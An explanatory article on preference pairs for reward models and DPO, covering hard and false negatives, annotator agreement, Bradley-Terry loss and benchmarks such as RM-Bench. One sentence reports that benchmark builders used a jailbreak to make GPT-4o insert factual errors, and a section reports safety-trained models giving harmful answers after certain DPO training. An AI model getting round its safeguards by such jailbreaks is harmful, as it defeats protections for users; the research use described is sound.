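# Hard negatives and annotator agreement in preference data

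## How preference pairs are collected and what they train

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, which does not by itself make it a good assistant. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next word on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions. Developers therefore train the model further on comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses, and marks one response as better. The prompt and the two responses form a preference pair. The response marked as better is the chosen response, and the other is the rejected response, or the negative. Training on many thousands of these pairs makes the model more likely to produce the kind of response that annotators choose.

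How much a pair contributes to training depends partly on its negative. An easy negative differs from the chosen response in a superficial or glaring way, such as being off topic or garbled. A hard negative resembles the chosen response, or looks as good, but is worse in a way that matters. The term comes from metric learning, in which a network learns to place matching items, such as two photographs of one face, close together. In that example, a hard negative is a photograph of a different person that the network places nearby. Researchers in document retrieval use the term for a passage that looks relevant to a query but does not answer it.

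The value of a pair also depends on the quality of its label. Inter-annotator agreement is how often different annotators give the same label to the same pair. Coefficients such as kappa adjust this for the agreement expected by chance. Annotators agree less often on which response is better as the two get closer in quality.

### From a prompt to a label

A language model writes its response one word at a time, drawing each word at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so the same prompt can yield different responses. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and two runs give "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney." An annotator who knows the answer chooses the first, and the second becomes the rejected response. It is a hard negative because it has the same wording as the chosen response except for one wrong fact.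 If the second run had produced "Kangaroos eat grass and live in groups", the rejected response would have been an easy negative. If the second run had produced "Canberra is Australia's capital city" and the annotator had still marked it as worse, the pair would have contained a false negative, which is a rejected response that is as good as the chosen one or better.

Teams have organised this step differently. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Meta's annotators for *Llama 2* (2023) wrote their own prompts and compared two responses from different variants of the model. Meta varied the sampling temperature, which sets how random the draws are, to make the responses more diverse. It collected the labels in weekly batches because each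 new version of the model wrote differently, and a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on responses unlike those it trained on. The collection grew to more than 1.4 million comparisons.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, documents a more recent procedure in unusual detail. The researchers collected responses from 17 models, using two different models for each prompt, and had three to five annotators judge each pair independently. Each annotator rated how strongly they preferred one response and justified the rating in 10 to 50 words. Annotators could search the web to check a claim but could not consult a language model. They needed a relevant degree for science prompts and work experience as software engineers for code prompts. They could also mark both responses as invalid, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. The final dataset contains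 40,476 pairs.

Some pairs involve no human annotator. In *Anyprefer*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled five responses per prompt, had a judge model rank them with the help of tools such as web search, and paired the top response with the bottom one. This favours pairs with a clear winner and tends to leave out the close competitors in the middle of the ranking, where many hard negatives would be.

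### Grades and ties

An annotator's choice can be binary or graded. Meta's annotators picked a winner and then rated it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Wang and colleagues used six steps, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no neutral point. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training language models from human feedback, Lambert contrasts a five-point scale that has a tie in the middle with the eight-point scale used for Anthropic's early Claude models, which requires annotators to favor one response. He notes that almost everyone reduces these grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

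An annotator who sees the two correct Canberra sentences and has no tie option must still pick one, and the other becomes a false negative. Teams usually deal with this by discarding the closest pairs. Wang and colleagues averaged the annotators' scores and left pairs that rounded to zero out of reward-model training. A mixture of "slightly better" votes in both directions could produce such a score. According to the survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic's researchers kept only comparisons in which the annotator expressed more than the weakest available preference. They gave all the remaining pairs equal weight and included no ties.

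The rated quality gap (how much better the chosen response is judged to be) also partly reflects who rated it. In the data of Wang and colleagues, one vendor's annotators, who handled general, science and code prompts, mostly gave middling-to-strong preferences, while another vendor's annotators, who handled prompts in languages other than English, gave ratings clustered around zero. The researchers suspected that the first vendor had trained its annotators, explicitly or not, to give firmer judgments, but they also allowed that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would leave smaller differences between the models' responses.

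### The Bradley-Terry model and the reward model

To train on these labels, developers need an assumption about how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 as a general method for paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a score, and that the probability of an annotator preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

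P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. The sign ≻ means "is preferred to", and r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores are each preferred half the time. A lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring response a 0.88 probability of being preferred, and a lead of 4 gives it 0.98. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting the scores until the human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

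A reward model is a neural network that estimates r. Developers typically start from a language model, replace the final layer, which outputs probabilities for the next word, with one that outputs a single number, and then adjust the network to minimise this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's choice. If the reward model gives the Canberra sentence 1.5 and the Sydney sentence −0.5, the margin is 2 and the loss is 0.13. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 2.13 if they are swapped. Minimising the loss therefore raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

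This formula doesn't depend on the strength of the preference, so a pair graded "significantly better" enters it in the same way as a pair graded "negligibly better". For Llama 2, Meta tried a variant that subtracts a number m from the margin before applying σ. The value of m was fixed for each grade and larger for stronger grades, so the reward model had to put a larger gap between the two scores when the preference was clear. The change improved the accuracy of the helpfulness reward model, mainly on pairs that were already easy to separate.

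When annotators rank K responses to a prompt, each response appears in K − 1 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in a single training example.

The Bradley-Terry model also does not allow ties. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) adopted two extensions from the statistics of the 1960s and 1970s. Rao and Kupper's extension assumes that a judge cannot perceive differences below some threshold α and declares a tie. The probability of a win falls to σ(margin − α), and the remaining probability goes to the tie. Chen and colleagues set α to log 3, so two evenly matched responses tie half the time and each win a quarter of the time. Davidson's extension instead makes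 the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities.

The trained reward model is then used for reinforcement learning. The language model generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. If the reward model scores Canberra and Sydney equally, this stage does not train the language model to favour the correct answer.

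### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same goal as reinforcement learning, which is to earn a high reward while staying close to a fixed reference model. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the language model gives to response y after prompt x, and π₀(y | x) for the reference model's probability. For any reward r, the best possible language model under that goal has a known form:

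π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The number β sets how strongly the goal penalises departures from the reference model, and Z(x) is a sum over every possible response that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing Z(x) is impractical. But solving the equation for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x)/π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x), and the last term is the same for both responses to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, again averaged over all pairs:

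loss = −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

This is the reward-model loss, except that a response's score is now β times the logarithm of a ratio. The ratio is the response's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model, which is usually a frozen copy of the starting model. When training starts, both responses have a ratio of 1, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that training has doubled the probability of the Canberra sentence and halved that of the Sydney sentence. The margin is then 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2), or about 0.14, and the loss is 0.63. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so it can also fall while the chosen response becomes less probable. Researchers call this likelihood displacement.

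### Three meanings of "hard"

Writers on preference data call a pair "hard", or its responses "similar", for at least three reasons. The two texts may be nearly identical. They may be close in quality. Or the model being trained may have trouble ranking them, giving the pair a small or negative margin and a high loss. These properties often occur together, but they are distinct, as the Australian example shows.

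The Canberra and Sydney sentences differ in only one of six words, but their quality differs about as much as it can. Wang and colleagues' guidelines rate correctness from 1, where all the information is wrong, to 5, where the response is completely correct. The Canberra sentence gets a 5 and the Sydney sentence a 1, and an annotator who knows the answer sees this at once. An annotator who believes that Sydney is the capital sees an equally large gap in the wrong direction, which is a good reason to allow web searches. Pairs that differ in most of their words but have no clear quality gap are just as common. Lambert shows two models' poems about an optimistic goldfish that differ in almost every line, and no fact determines which is better.

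How hard a pair is for the model depends on both the pair and the model, and it changes during training. The Canberra–Sydney pair might be hard for a small model and trivial for a larger one. In both losses, a pair pushes on the margin with a strength proportional to σ(−margin), which is 0.88 at a margin of −2, 0.5 at zero, and 0.02 at a margin of 4. A pair that the model ranks wrongly therefore contributes much more than one it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting in DPO, the language model could degenerate.

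A high loss can also come from a bad label. The examples below show how a reward model that already ranks capitals correctly would score the three possible negatives when the chosen response is "The capital of Australia is Canberra."

| Rejected response | Difference in text | Quality gap | Margin and loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Australia is Sydney." (hard negative) | One word | Large | Large margin, low loss |
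| "Canberra is Australia's capital city." (false negative) | Reworded, same content | None | Margin near zero, loss near 0.69 |
| "Kangaroos eat grass and live in groups." (easy negative) | Almost total | Large | Large margin, low loss |

Only the mislabelled pair has a high loss under this model. Someone who selected training pairs by loss alone would therefore choose the false negative and miss the hard negative.

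Published work does not always keep these meanings apart. In *Llama 2*, "similar responses" are pairs that annotators graded as close in quality, whatever their wording. Chen and colleagues use "tied pairs" to mean pairs with a small quality gap in one task and pairs that are difficult for a model in another. For translation, they generated 32 versions of each sentence and took the two non-identical ones with the closest automatic quality scores. For summaries, they took the pair with the smallest margin under a model they had already trained with DPO.

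This is understandable, since the two tend to go together. Meta's helpfulness reward model correctly ranked 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs in its own test set, but only 54.7% of the "negligibly better / unsure" pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The conflict with annotator agreement comes from a small difference in quality, not from similar text. If two sentences are identical except that one names the wrong city, annotators need not disagree, as long as they know the answer or can look it up.

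## Why a close but wrong response teaches a reward model more

A reward model learns only from the difference between two responses' scores. Once it separates a pair by a wide margin, that pair has almost no further effect on it. Whatever the two responses have in common drops out of the update, so if the rejected response matches the chosen one in length, tone and layout, the model can learn only from the error. Hard negatives are useful for both reasons. But the difference can also be too small, because when two responses are almost equally good, the annotator's choice between them is close to random.

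### How the loss weights each pair

Pairs count for less as their margins grow, as noted earlier, and the gradient of the loss explains why. With m for the margin, the loss for one pair is −log σ(m). Training moves the network's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The derivative of log σ(m) with respect to m is 1 − σ(m), so by the chain rule that direction is

−∇loss = (1 − σ(m)) · ( ∇r(x, y⁺) − ∇r(x, y⁻) )

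The symbol ∇ is the gradient, a list of numbers showing how much a quantity would change if each parameter rose slightly. The bracket on the right is the direction that raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. The factor in front is the pair's weight, which equals the probability the reward model currently assigns to the annotator picking the rejected response.

Suppose a reward model scores "The capital of Australia is Canberra" 4 points above the off-topic sentence about kangaroos, but only 0.2 points above the sentence naming Sydney. The kangaroo pair has a weight of 0.018 and the Sydney pair a weight of 0.45, about 25 times as much. Zhao (2026) derives the same weighting factor for DPO in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

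Hard negatives don't have this advantage at the start of training. The final layer is new, so the scores are nearly equal and every pair has a weight of about 0.5. Hard negatives get more weight than easy pairs only as the margins of the easy pairs grow. A wrong label can also have a large weight. If an annotator mistakenly prefers Sydney, and the model already ranks Canberra 4 points higher, the pair gets a weight of 0.98.

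### What both responses share cancels out

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient of a response's score is its list of feature values, and the bracket in the formula is the chosen response's values minus the rejected one's. If both responses are equally long, the difference in length is zero, so the pair can't change the weight on length.

Suppose a reward model has three features, each 1 or 0, for whether the answer is correct, whether it is long, and whether it has formatting such as headings. All three weights start at zero and the step size is 1. In an easy pair, the chosen answer has all three features and the rejected answer has none, so the difference is (1, 1, 1). In a hard pair, the answers differ only in correctness, so the difference is (1, 0, 0). Both pairs start with a margin of zero, and the first step adds half the difference to the weights. With an equal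 mix of easy and hard pairs, each step uses the average of the two updates.

The test is whether a right answer that is short and plain scores higher than a wrong one that is long and formatted.

| Training | Weights on correct, long, formatted | Score of the right, plain answer | Score of the wrong, formatted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy pair, one step | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Hard pair, one step | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
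| Equal mix, one step | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Equal mix, two steps | 0.82, 0.38, 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

More easy pairs of this kind would not fix the first result, because they raise all three model weights equally. The wrong answer would still score twice as much as the right one. In the mix, the hard pair breaks the tie at the second step, partly because it now has more weight in the update than the easy pair. The hard pair has a margin of 0.5 and a weight of 0.38, while the easy pair has a margin of 1 and a weight of 0.27.

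Training on the hard pair doesn't change the weights on length and formatting, so they stayed at zero only because they started there. If the weights had started at (0, 1, 1), training on the hard pair alone would take eight steps to raise the weight on correctness above 2, the threshold for the right answer to win. This matters for real reward models because they start from a language model that already represents length, style and many other features. To lower the weight on length, the data must include pairs in which the chosen response is shorter.

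### Close pairs also produce small updates

The final layer of a large reward model is usually a weighted sum of a few thousand numbers, called the response's representation, that the rest of the network computes from the response. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, showed that the size of an update to the final layer is exactly the pair's weight, 1 − σ(m), times the distance between the two responses' representations. For the rest of the network, they derived an upper bound of the same form, assuming that the network is smooth.

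The subtraction that removes shared features also shrinks the update. In the three-feature example, the easy pair's first step is 1.7 times as long as the hard pair's. The Sydney pair gets 25 times the kangaroo pair's weight, but their updates would be the same size if the kangaroo pair's representations were 25 times as far apart as the Sydney pair's.

Xie and colleagues checked this on RewardBench, a set of labelled pairs for testing reward models. Among pairs with nearly the same margin, the gradient grew with the distance between the representations of the two responses. The reasoning pairs, where the chosen solution may differ from the rejected one by a single logical error, had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients of any category. Safety pairs, such as a refusal and a harmful answer, had much larger distances.

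The remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the average distance in recent batches divided by the pair's own distance. The tests used two reward models, of 2 and 3 billion parameters, each trained separately on two datasets. Accuracy on reasoning pairs rose in all four cases, by 3 to 8 percentage points, and average accuracy rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points. Most of the pairs that only NormBT ranked correctly had small distances. But accuracy on Chat-Hard, a category of difficult chat pairs, changed by less than 0.6 points in either direction, and in one case accuracy on ordinary chat fell by more than 2 points.

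These results support the idea that standard training underuses close pairs. But NormBT cannot distinguish a hard negative from a false one. The sentence "Canberra is Australia's capital city" would probably also lie close to the chosen response, and NormBT would also give more weight to a label that marks it as worse. Xie and colleagues argue that in well-curated data, people often clearly prefer one response in a close pair, and their method depends on this.

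### Editing one fact in a caption

The most direct test of the cancellation argument comes from reward models for images and text. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained one without any human preference labels. They used existing image captions as the chosen responses and made most of the rejected responses by editing those captions, for example changing "two brown horses beside a red fence" so that the fence was blue. The scorer was a single linear layer on top of a frozen vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, and in the smallest version it had only 2,048 trainable parameters.

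They first asked what such training would converge to if the scorer could assign any score to any response. Their answer, up to a constant and a scale factor, is

score(y) = log( probability of y among chosen responses / probability of y among rejected responses )

Any feature that is more common among the chosen responses therefore raises the score, whether or not it makes a response better. If people wrote the chosen captions and a model wrote the rejected ones, the two sets would differ in author, length and style as well as accuracy, and "the reward learns every one of those differences", as the researchers put it. However, the proof covers only comparisons between captions of different images, which made up seven eighths of the comparisons in each batch. It also assumes that any caption could be either chosen or rejected, which was not true of their data.

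A second result is more useful for the linear scorer they actually trained. Under a simple penalty on large weights, the best weights are proportional to the average difference between chosen and rejected features, with each pair weighted by the probability that the scorer gets it wrong. The three-feature example showed the same weighting after one training step, while this result describes the weights once training has converged.

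Li and colleagues also trained a scorer to prefer human captions over a model's captions for the same images. On Multimodal RewardBench, where both responses come from models, it was right 36% of the time, well below the 50% from guessing. In all four tests where it picked the best of 16 captions, its picks mentioned absent objects more often than random picks did. The scorer had apparently learned to recognise human authorship.

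Negatives that were too easy failed in a different way. When the rejected response was the caption of another image, the model reached 99% accuracy in training but only 55.9% on the benchmark, slightly below the untrained model's 56.3%. Edited captions of the same image gave 58.2%. A calculation in the paper shows why swapped captions can teach so little. Suppose that 90% of captions are accurate, whatever their topic. Then 90% of both the chosen and the rejected captions are accurate, so accuracy has no effect on the score and only the match between topic and image matters. If the rejected caption instead keeps the topic and flips the accuracy, the optimal margin in favour of the accurate version is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, even though one label in ten is wrong.

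With 15,000 pairs each, scorers trained on single-word edits did better than scorers trained on RLAIF-V, a curated preference dataset, by 57.4% to 54.4% on five categories of Multimodal RewardBench and by 70.9% to 66.0% on VL-RewardBench. But the edited captions were longer, so the two groups were not trained on equal amounts of text. The RLAIF-V scorers also caught up when the researchers trained the whole network, reaching 61.3% on the same five categories. The largest edit-trained scorer, built on a model with 32 billion parameters, reached 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with a published 65.8% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

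The number of edits had little effect on benchmark accuracy. Li and colleagues changed one word per caption, three words, or every word they could, which came to 13.6 on average. More edits made the training pairs much easier to tell apart, and accuracy on held-out pairs of the same kind rose from 82% to 99.6%. Yet accuracy stayed between 67.3% and 68.1% on Multimodal RewardBench, and between 70.7% and 71.3% on VL-RewardBench. Each figure comes from a single run, so small effects could have gone unnoticed. But if hard negatives helped mainly because low-margin pairs get more weight in training, training on the most heavily edited captions should have led to lower benchmark accuracy. It seems to have mattered more that the responses in each pair differed in facts and little else.

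The experiments also show that holding a feature fixed within pairs doesn't set the scorer's weight on it to zero. Two thirds of the edited captions were exactly as long as the originals, but scores still fell with length when the scorer was built on a 2-billion-parameter model (a correlation of −0.57) and rose with length when it was built on an 8-billion-parameter one (+0.44). Each batch also compared captions from different images, and those captions did differ in length.

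A scorer trained on edits learns about the errors in those edits, which may differ from the errors it later has to judge. The scorers ranked a caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time. But when choosing among 16 captions a model generated for one image, they did no better than the model's default caption. The researchers then retrained the scorer on 3,462 pairs of the model's own right and wrong outputs, sorted by automatic checks. The rate of captions mentioning an absent object was 5.1 percentage points lower among the scorer's selections than among the default captions, although the same kind of check both labeled the captions and measured this result. The retrained scorer's accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% to 61.5%. A negative that is close to the chosen response can therefore still be the wrong one to train on if its mistakes are unlike those of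 the model the scorer has to judge.

### When two responses are too close

Zhao notes that obviously bad rejected responses may teach only coarse preferences, such as when to refuse or how to format an answer, while labels for pairs that are too similar may be noisy and expensive. This trade-off can be roughly quantified using the theory of experimental design.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) point out in *Reviving The Classics* that a Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward is an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. Statisticians have long known how to choose informative data for such a regression, and they usually measure how informative the data is by its Fisher information. The more Fisher information a dataset holds about a weight, the more precisely one can estimate that weight.

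Consider one feature with true weight w, and a pair whose responses differ by t in that feature and in nothing else. Their true scores differ by d = wt, and annotators choose the better response with probability p = σ(d). The pair's information about w is t² · p(1 − p). Because w is the same for every pair, this is proportional to

d² · p(1 − p), with p = σ(d)

The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the label. It is largest when the outcome is a toss-up and shrinks towards zero as the outcome becomes certain. The factor d² is zero at a toss-up and grows as the outcome becomes more certain. Their product peaks where d · tanh(d/2) = 2, near d = 2.4.

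| Difference in true score, d | Chance that an annotator picks the better response | Information, relative to the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 13% |
| 1 | 73% | 45% |
| 2.4 | 92% | 100% |
| 4 | 98% | 64% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 20% |

One pair at the peak provides as much information as about 44 pairs at d = 0.2. Annotators also mostly agree on the most informative pairs. Two annotators who each choose independently with p = 0.92 give the same label about 85% of the time, compared with barely more than half the time at d = 0.2.

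This is consistent with the gradient formula, even though the formula gives the largest weights to pairs with small margins. The labels on those pairs are nearly random, so the large weights push the model in nearly random directions. At d = 0.2, annotators prefer the worse response 45% of the time, and those labels cancel most of the effect of the others. At the true weights, Fisher information is the average squared size of the update, so it depends on both the weight from the loss and the distance that Xie and colleagues studied. When the margin is large, the label is reliable but predictable. Shen and colleagues compare this to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either of them is.

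They tested eight rules for choosing which pairs to label, using three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and two of Anthropic's datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. They used existing reward models in place of human annotators. Two versions of a rule that maximises the determinant of the information matrix gave the best results. This rule favours pairs that differ in varied ways and have uncertain outcomes. Both versions did better than choosing the pairs whose predicted outcome was closest to even, or those with the widest predicted gap. This supports the general form of the calculation, though reward models may not disagree in the way people do.

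The exact figure of 2.4 depends on strong assumptions. Annotators must err exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the pair must differ in one direction only, and the goal must be to estimate a weight precisely. The best choice of pairs also depends on the weights being estimated, which is why *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) uses the term "locally optimal". Many designs avoid this problem by assuming in advance that all alternatives are equally good. As *Optimal 2^K Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* (2019) explains, the information is then the same as in a linear model. The variance factor stays at one quarter, so the peak disappears and pairs that are further apart are always more informative. Experiments that vary the quality gap, covered in a later section, are a better guide to practice than the figure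 of 2.4.

The distance d is also a difference in quality, not in wording, so it is large for the Canberra and Sydney sentences when the annotator knows the answer. The calculation doesn't apply directly when the label comes from the way the pair was made. Someone who changes "red fence" to "blue fence" in a caption knows which version is worse without asking anyone, so a small edit doesn't make the label noisier.

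### The parallel with contrastive learning

Researchers in contrastive learning met a similar problem earlier. Their field is closely related to metric learning, where the term "hard negative" comes from. The link is fairly direct, since Li and colleagues treat their own training objective as a form of contrastive estimation. In 2015 Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin trained Google's face-recognition system FaceNet on triplets: a photograph, another of the same person, and one of somebody else. They found that always using the most similar photograph of somebody else could ruin training early on, with the network giving every photograph the same representation. They instead used "semi-hard" negatives, which are further from the first photograph than the matching one is, but by less than the required margin.

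Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive learning with hard negative samples*, worked with data that had no class labels. They sampled a negative more often the closer it was to the item it was compared with, and corrected for the chance that a close "negative" belonged to the same class as that item. This improved results on later tasks.

Both groups concluded that negatives should be hard but need safeguards, for different reasons. In FaceNet the identities were known, and the problem was optimisation. Robinson and colleagues had to deal with false negatives, which is closer to the problem in preference data. They could correct for these on average by assuming how common each class was. A preference dataset has no fixed classes, so an annotator or the method used to make the pair has to determine whether each close response is really worse.

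## What goes wrong when the rejected responses are too easy

Easy negatives need little checking because it is obvious which response is worse. But if every rejected response is also shorter, plainer or clumsier than the chosen one, a reward model can rank all the pairs correctly without using their content. The loss is then low, accuracy on new pairs of the same kind is high, and the annotators agree with each other. The weakness appears only when the reward model has to compare responses that are all fluent and on topic.

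### Length and formatting as shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training pairs but isn't what makes a response good. In the three-feature example, easy pairs gave length and formatting as much weight as correctness. Real data is less extreme, but even a mild imbalance can teach a shortcut. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a count of open preference datasets in which the longer response was chosen 56 to 63% of the time. Reward models trained on such data gave scores that tracked length much more strongly than the labels did.

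Suppose that annotators prefer the longer response in 60% of pairs and that the reward model can find no other difference between the two responses. The model then minimises its loss by scoring the longer response higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. This margin is small, but it favours the longer response in every such pair, so the model ranks the longer response first 100% of the time.

In *RM-Bench*, for example, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used a reward model with 8 billion parameters to score three explanations of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. The correct explanation scored 4.48. Replacing the word "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66.

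### When the two responses come from different models

Authorship is harder to control than length because it shows in many small habits of wording. Developers often create this shortcut themselves by using a strong model's response as the chosen one and a weaker model's as the rejected one, which saves the cost of labelling.

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this practice in safety training. They gave six language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters some ordinary safety training, then ran DPO on each with pairs built in several ways from the same 10,000 prompts. Afterwards they tried to draw out harmful answers with 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o graded the responses. The table gives the percentage of responses that received the worst grade for three of the six models.

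| How the pairs were made | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's response chosen, the model's own rejected | 56 | 52 | 66 |
| Best and worst from a pool of 11 models | 30 | 5 | 39 |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 27 | 25 | 41 |
| Best and worst of the model's own responses | 16 | 3 | 29 |

Across all six models, those trained on the GPT-4o pairs gave harmful answers 30 to 66% of the time, compared with 1 to 29% for those trained on pairs made entirely from their own responses. With the GPT-4o pairs, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. A linear classifier also separated the chosen responses from the rejected ones with almost no overlap. Wang and colleagues concluded that the models had learned superficial cues instead of a rule about safety.

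They could not identify the cue. With a similar dataset, which paired human-chosen responses with the model's own, the rate of harmful answers was 51%. It was 49% after they matched the average lengths, 60% after they removed stray formatting, and 53% when they kept only pairs that were equally relevant to the prompt. The test used only 100 prompts, so changes of 2 points mean little.

Bad labels may explain part of the result. In the GPT-4o pairs, the model's own response was always the rejected one, whether or not it was worse. The models had already had safety training, so some of those responses were probably sound refusals, false negatives that DPO would have trained the models away from. The results from the pool of 11 models don't show how much this mattered, because using the pool changed two things at once. A reward model chose the best and worst responses, and any of the 11 models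 could supply either one, so authorship also predicted the label less well. The experiment is therefore good evidence against always rejecting the model's own response in favor of GPT-4o's, but weaker evidence about why doing so fails.

### Why ordinary test accuracy hides the problem

Developers usually measure accuracy on pairs held out from the same dataset. If the rejected responses are easy in the training pairs, they are just as easy in the held-out pairs, so the same shortcut works on both. The reward model in the three-feature example would rank every new easy pair correctly after one training step, but it would still score a long, formatted wrong answer higher than a short right one.

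Public benchmarks can have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues criticised earlier tests for often pairing a stronger model's response with a weaker model's, as many training sets do. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the reward model ArmoRM at 90.4% on RewardBench, the first widely used test of such models, but at 67.7% on RM-Bench, which uses more subtle errors. Another model, SteerLM-RM-70B, drops from 88.8% to 52.5%, which is close to guessing. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 open reward models and found that a rise from about 80% to over 90% on RewardBench did not consistently bring better results on seven newer benchmarks.

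### How RM-Bench separates substance from style

RM-Bench contains 1,327 prompts on chat, code, mathematics and safety. For most of them, GPT-4o wrote both the chosen and the rejected response, so authorship is little help in telling the two apart. In the chat category, Liu and colleagues used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's training, to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into correct answers, and human annotators checked both versions. For code and mathematics, they sampled several solutions, checked them using unit tests and known answers, and kept one right and one wrong.

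Safety prompts needed a different method. If a question is harmless but sounds alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, the rejected response is a refusal. If the request is harmful, the rejected response complies, and it comes from a different model without safety restrictions. Reward models can therefore use the authorship shortcut on the harmful requests, which may be one reason they do much better on safety than on other prompts.

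Each response has three versions: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. GPT-4o wrote the first two by rewriting the original Markdown answers. Pairing each chosen version with each rejected version gives nine comparisons per prompt.

| Style of the chosen response | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed with Markdown |
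|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Easy accuracy is the average over the three comparisons in which the correct response has the more elaborate style, so a preference for long, formatted text helps. Normal accuracy covers the three comparisons with matching styles, and hard accuracy covers the three in which the wrong response is more elaborate. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on all three measures. The gap between easy and hard accuracy measures how much a model relies on style, while normal accuracy better indicates whether it can recognise the error. The matching is only approximate, since the detailed chat responses average 351 tokens (words or parts of words) when correct and 406 when wrong.

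In 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average of nearly 40 reward models, at 70.1%, but it scored only 46.6% on hard comparisons, below the 50% expected from guessing. Its accuracy on hard comparisons was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. A much larger model, with 340 billion parameters, still scored only 56.1% on hard comparisons.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
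| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (2024) | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024) | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Strongest Skywork-Reward-V2 model (2025) | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

SOLAR, a chat model trained with DPO, had the opposite bias and did best when the correct response was the plainer one. Its normal accuracy was lower than the other two 2024 models', so its high hard accuracy doesn't indicate better judgment.

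The best reward models no longer fail this test. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that the strongest model in its series scores 93.5% on hard comparisons, and no model in the series has more than 8 billion parameters. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports overall scores of 92.8% for another model from that series and 91.5% for a judge built on the language model Qwen3.5-27B, but only 75.4% for an older reward model with 70 billion parameters.

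Reward models trained on ordinary preference data still do much better on easy comparisons than on hard ones. In *AdaJudge*, Miao, Liang and Du (2026) trained several on HelpSteer3-Preference, a carefully annotated NVIDIA dataset in which the two responses to a prompt come from different models. A standard reward model built on Qwen3-8B scored 93.1% on easy comparisons and 34.8% on hard ones. We would expect this gap if the reward model had learned to prefer certain styles from differences between the models that wrote the responses, but nobody has repeated the test with equally well-labelled pairs from a single model.

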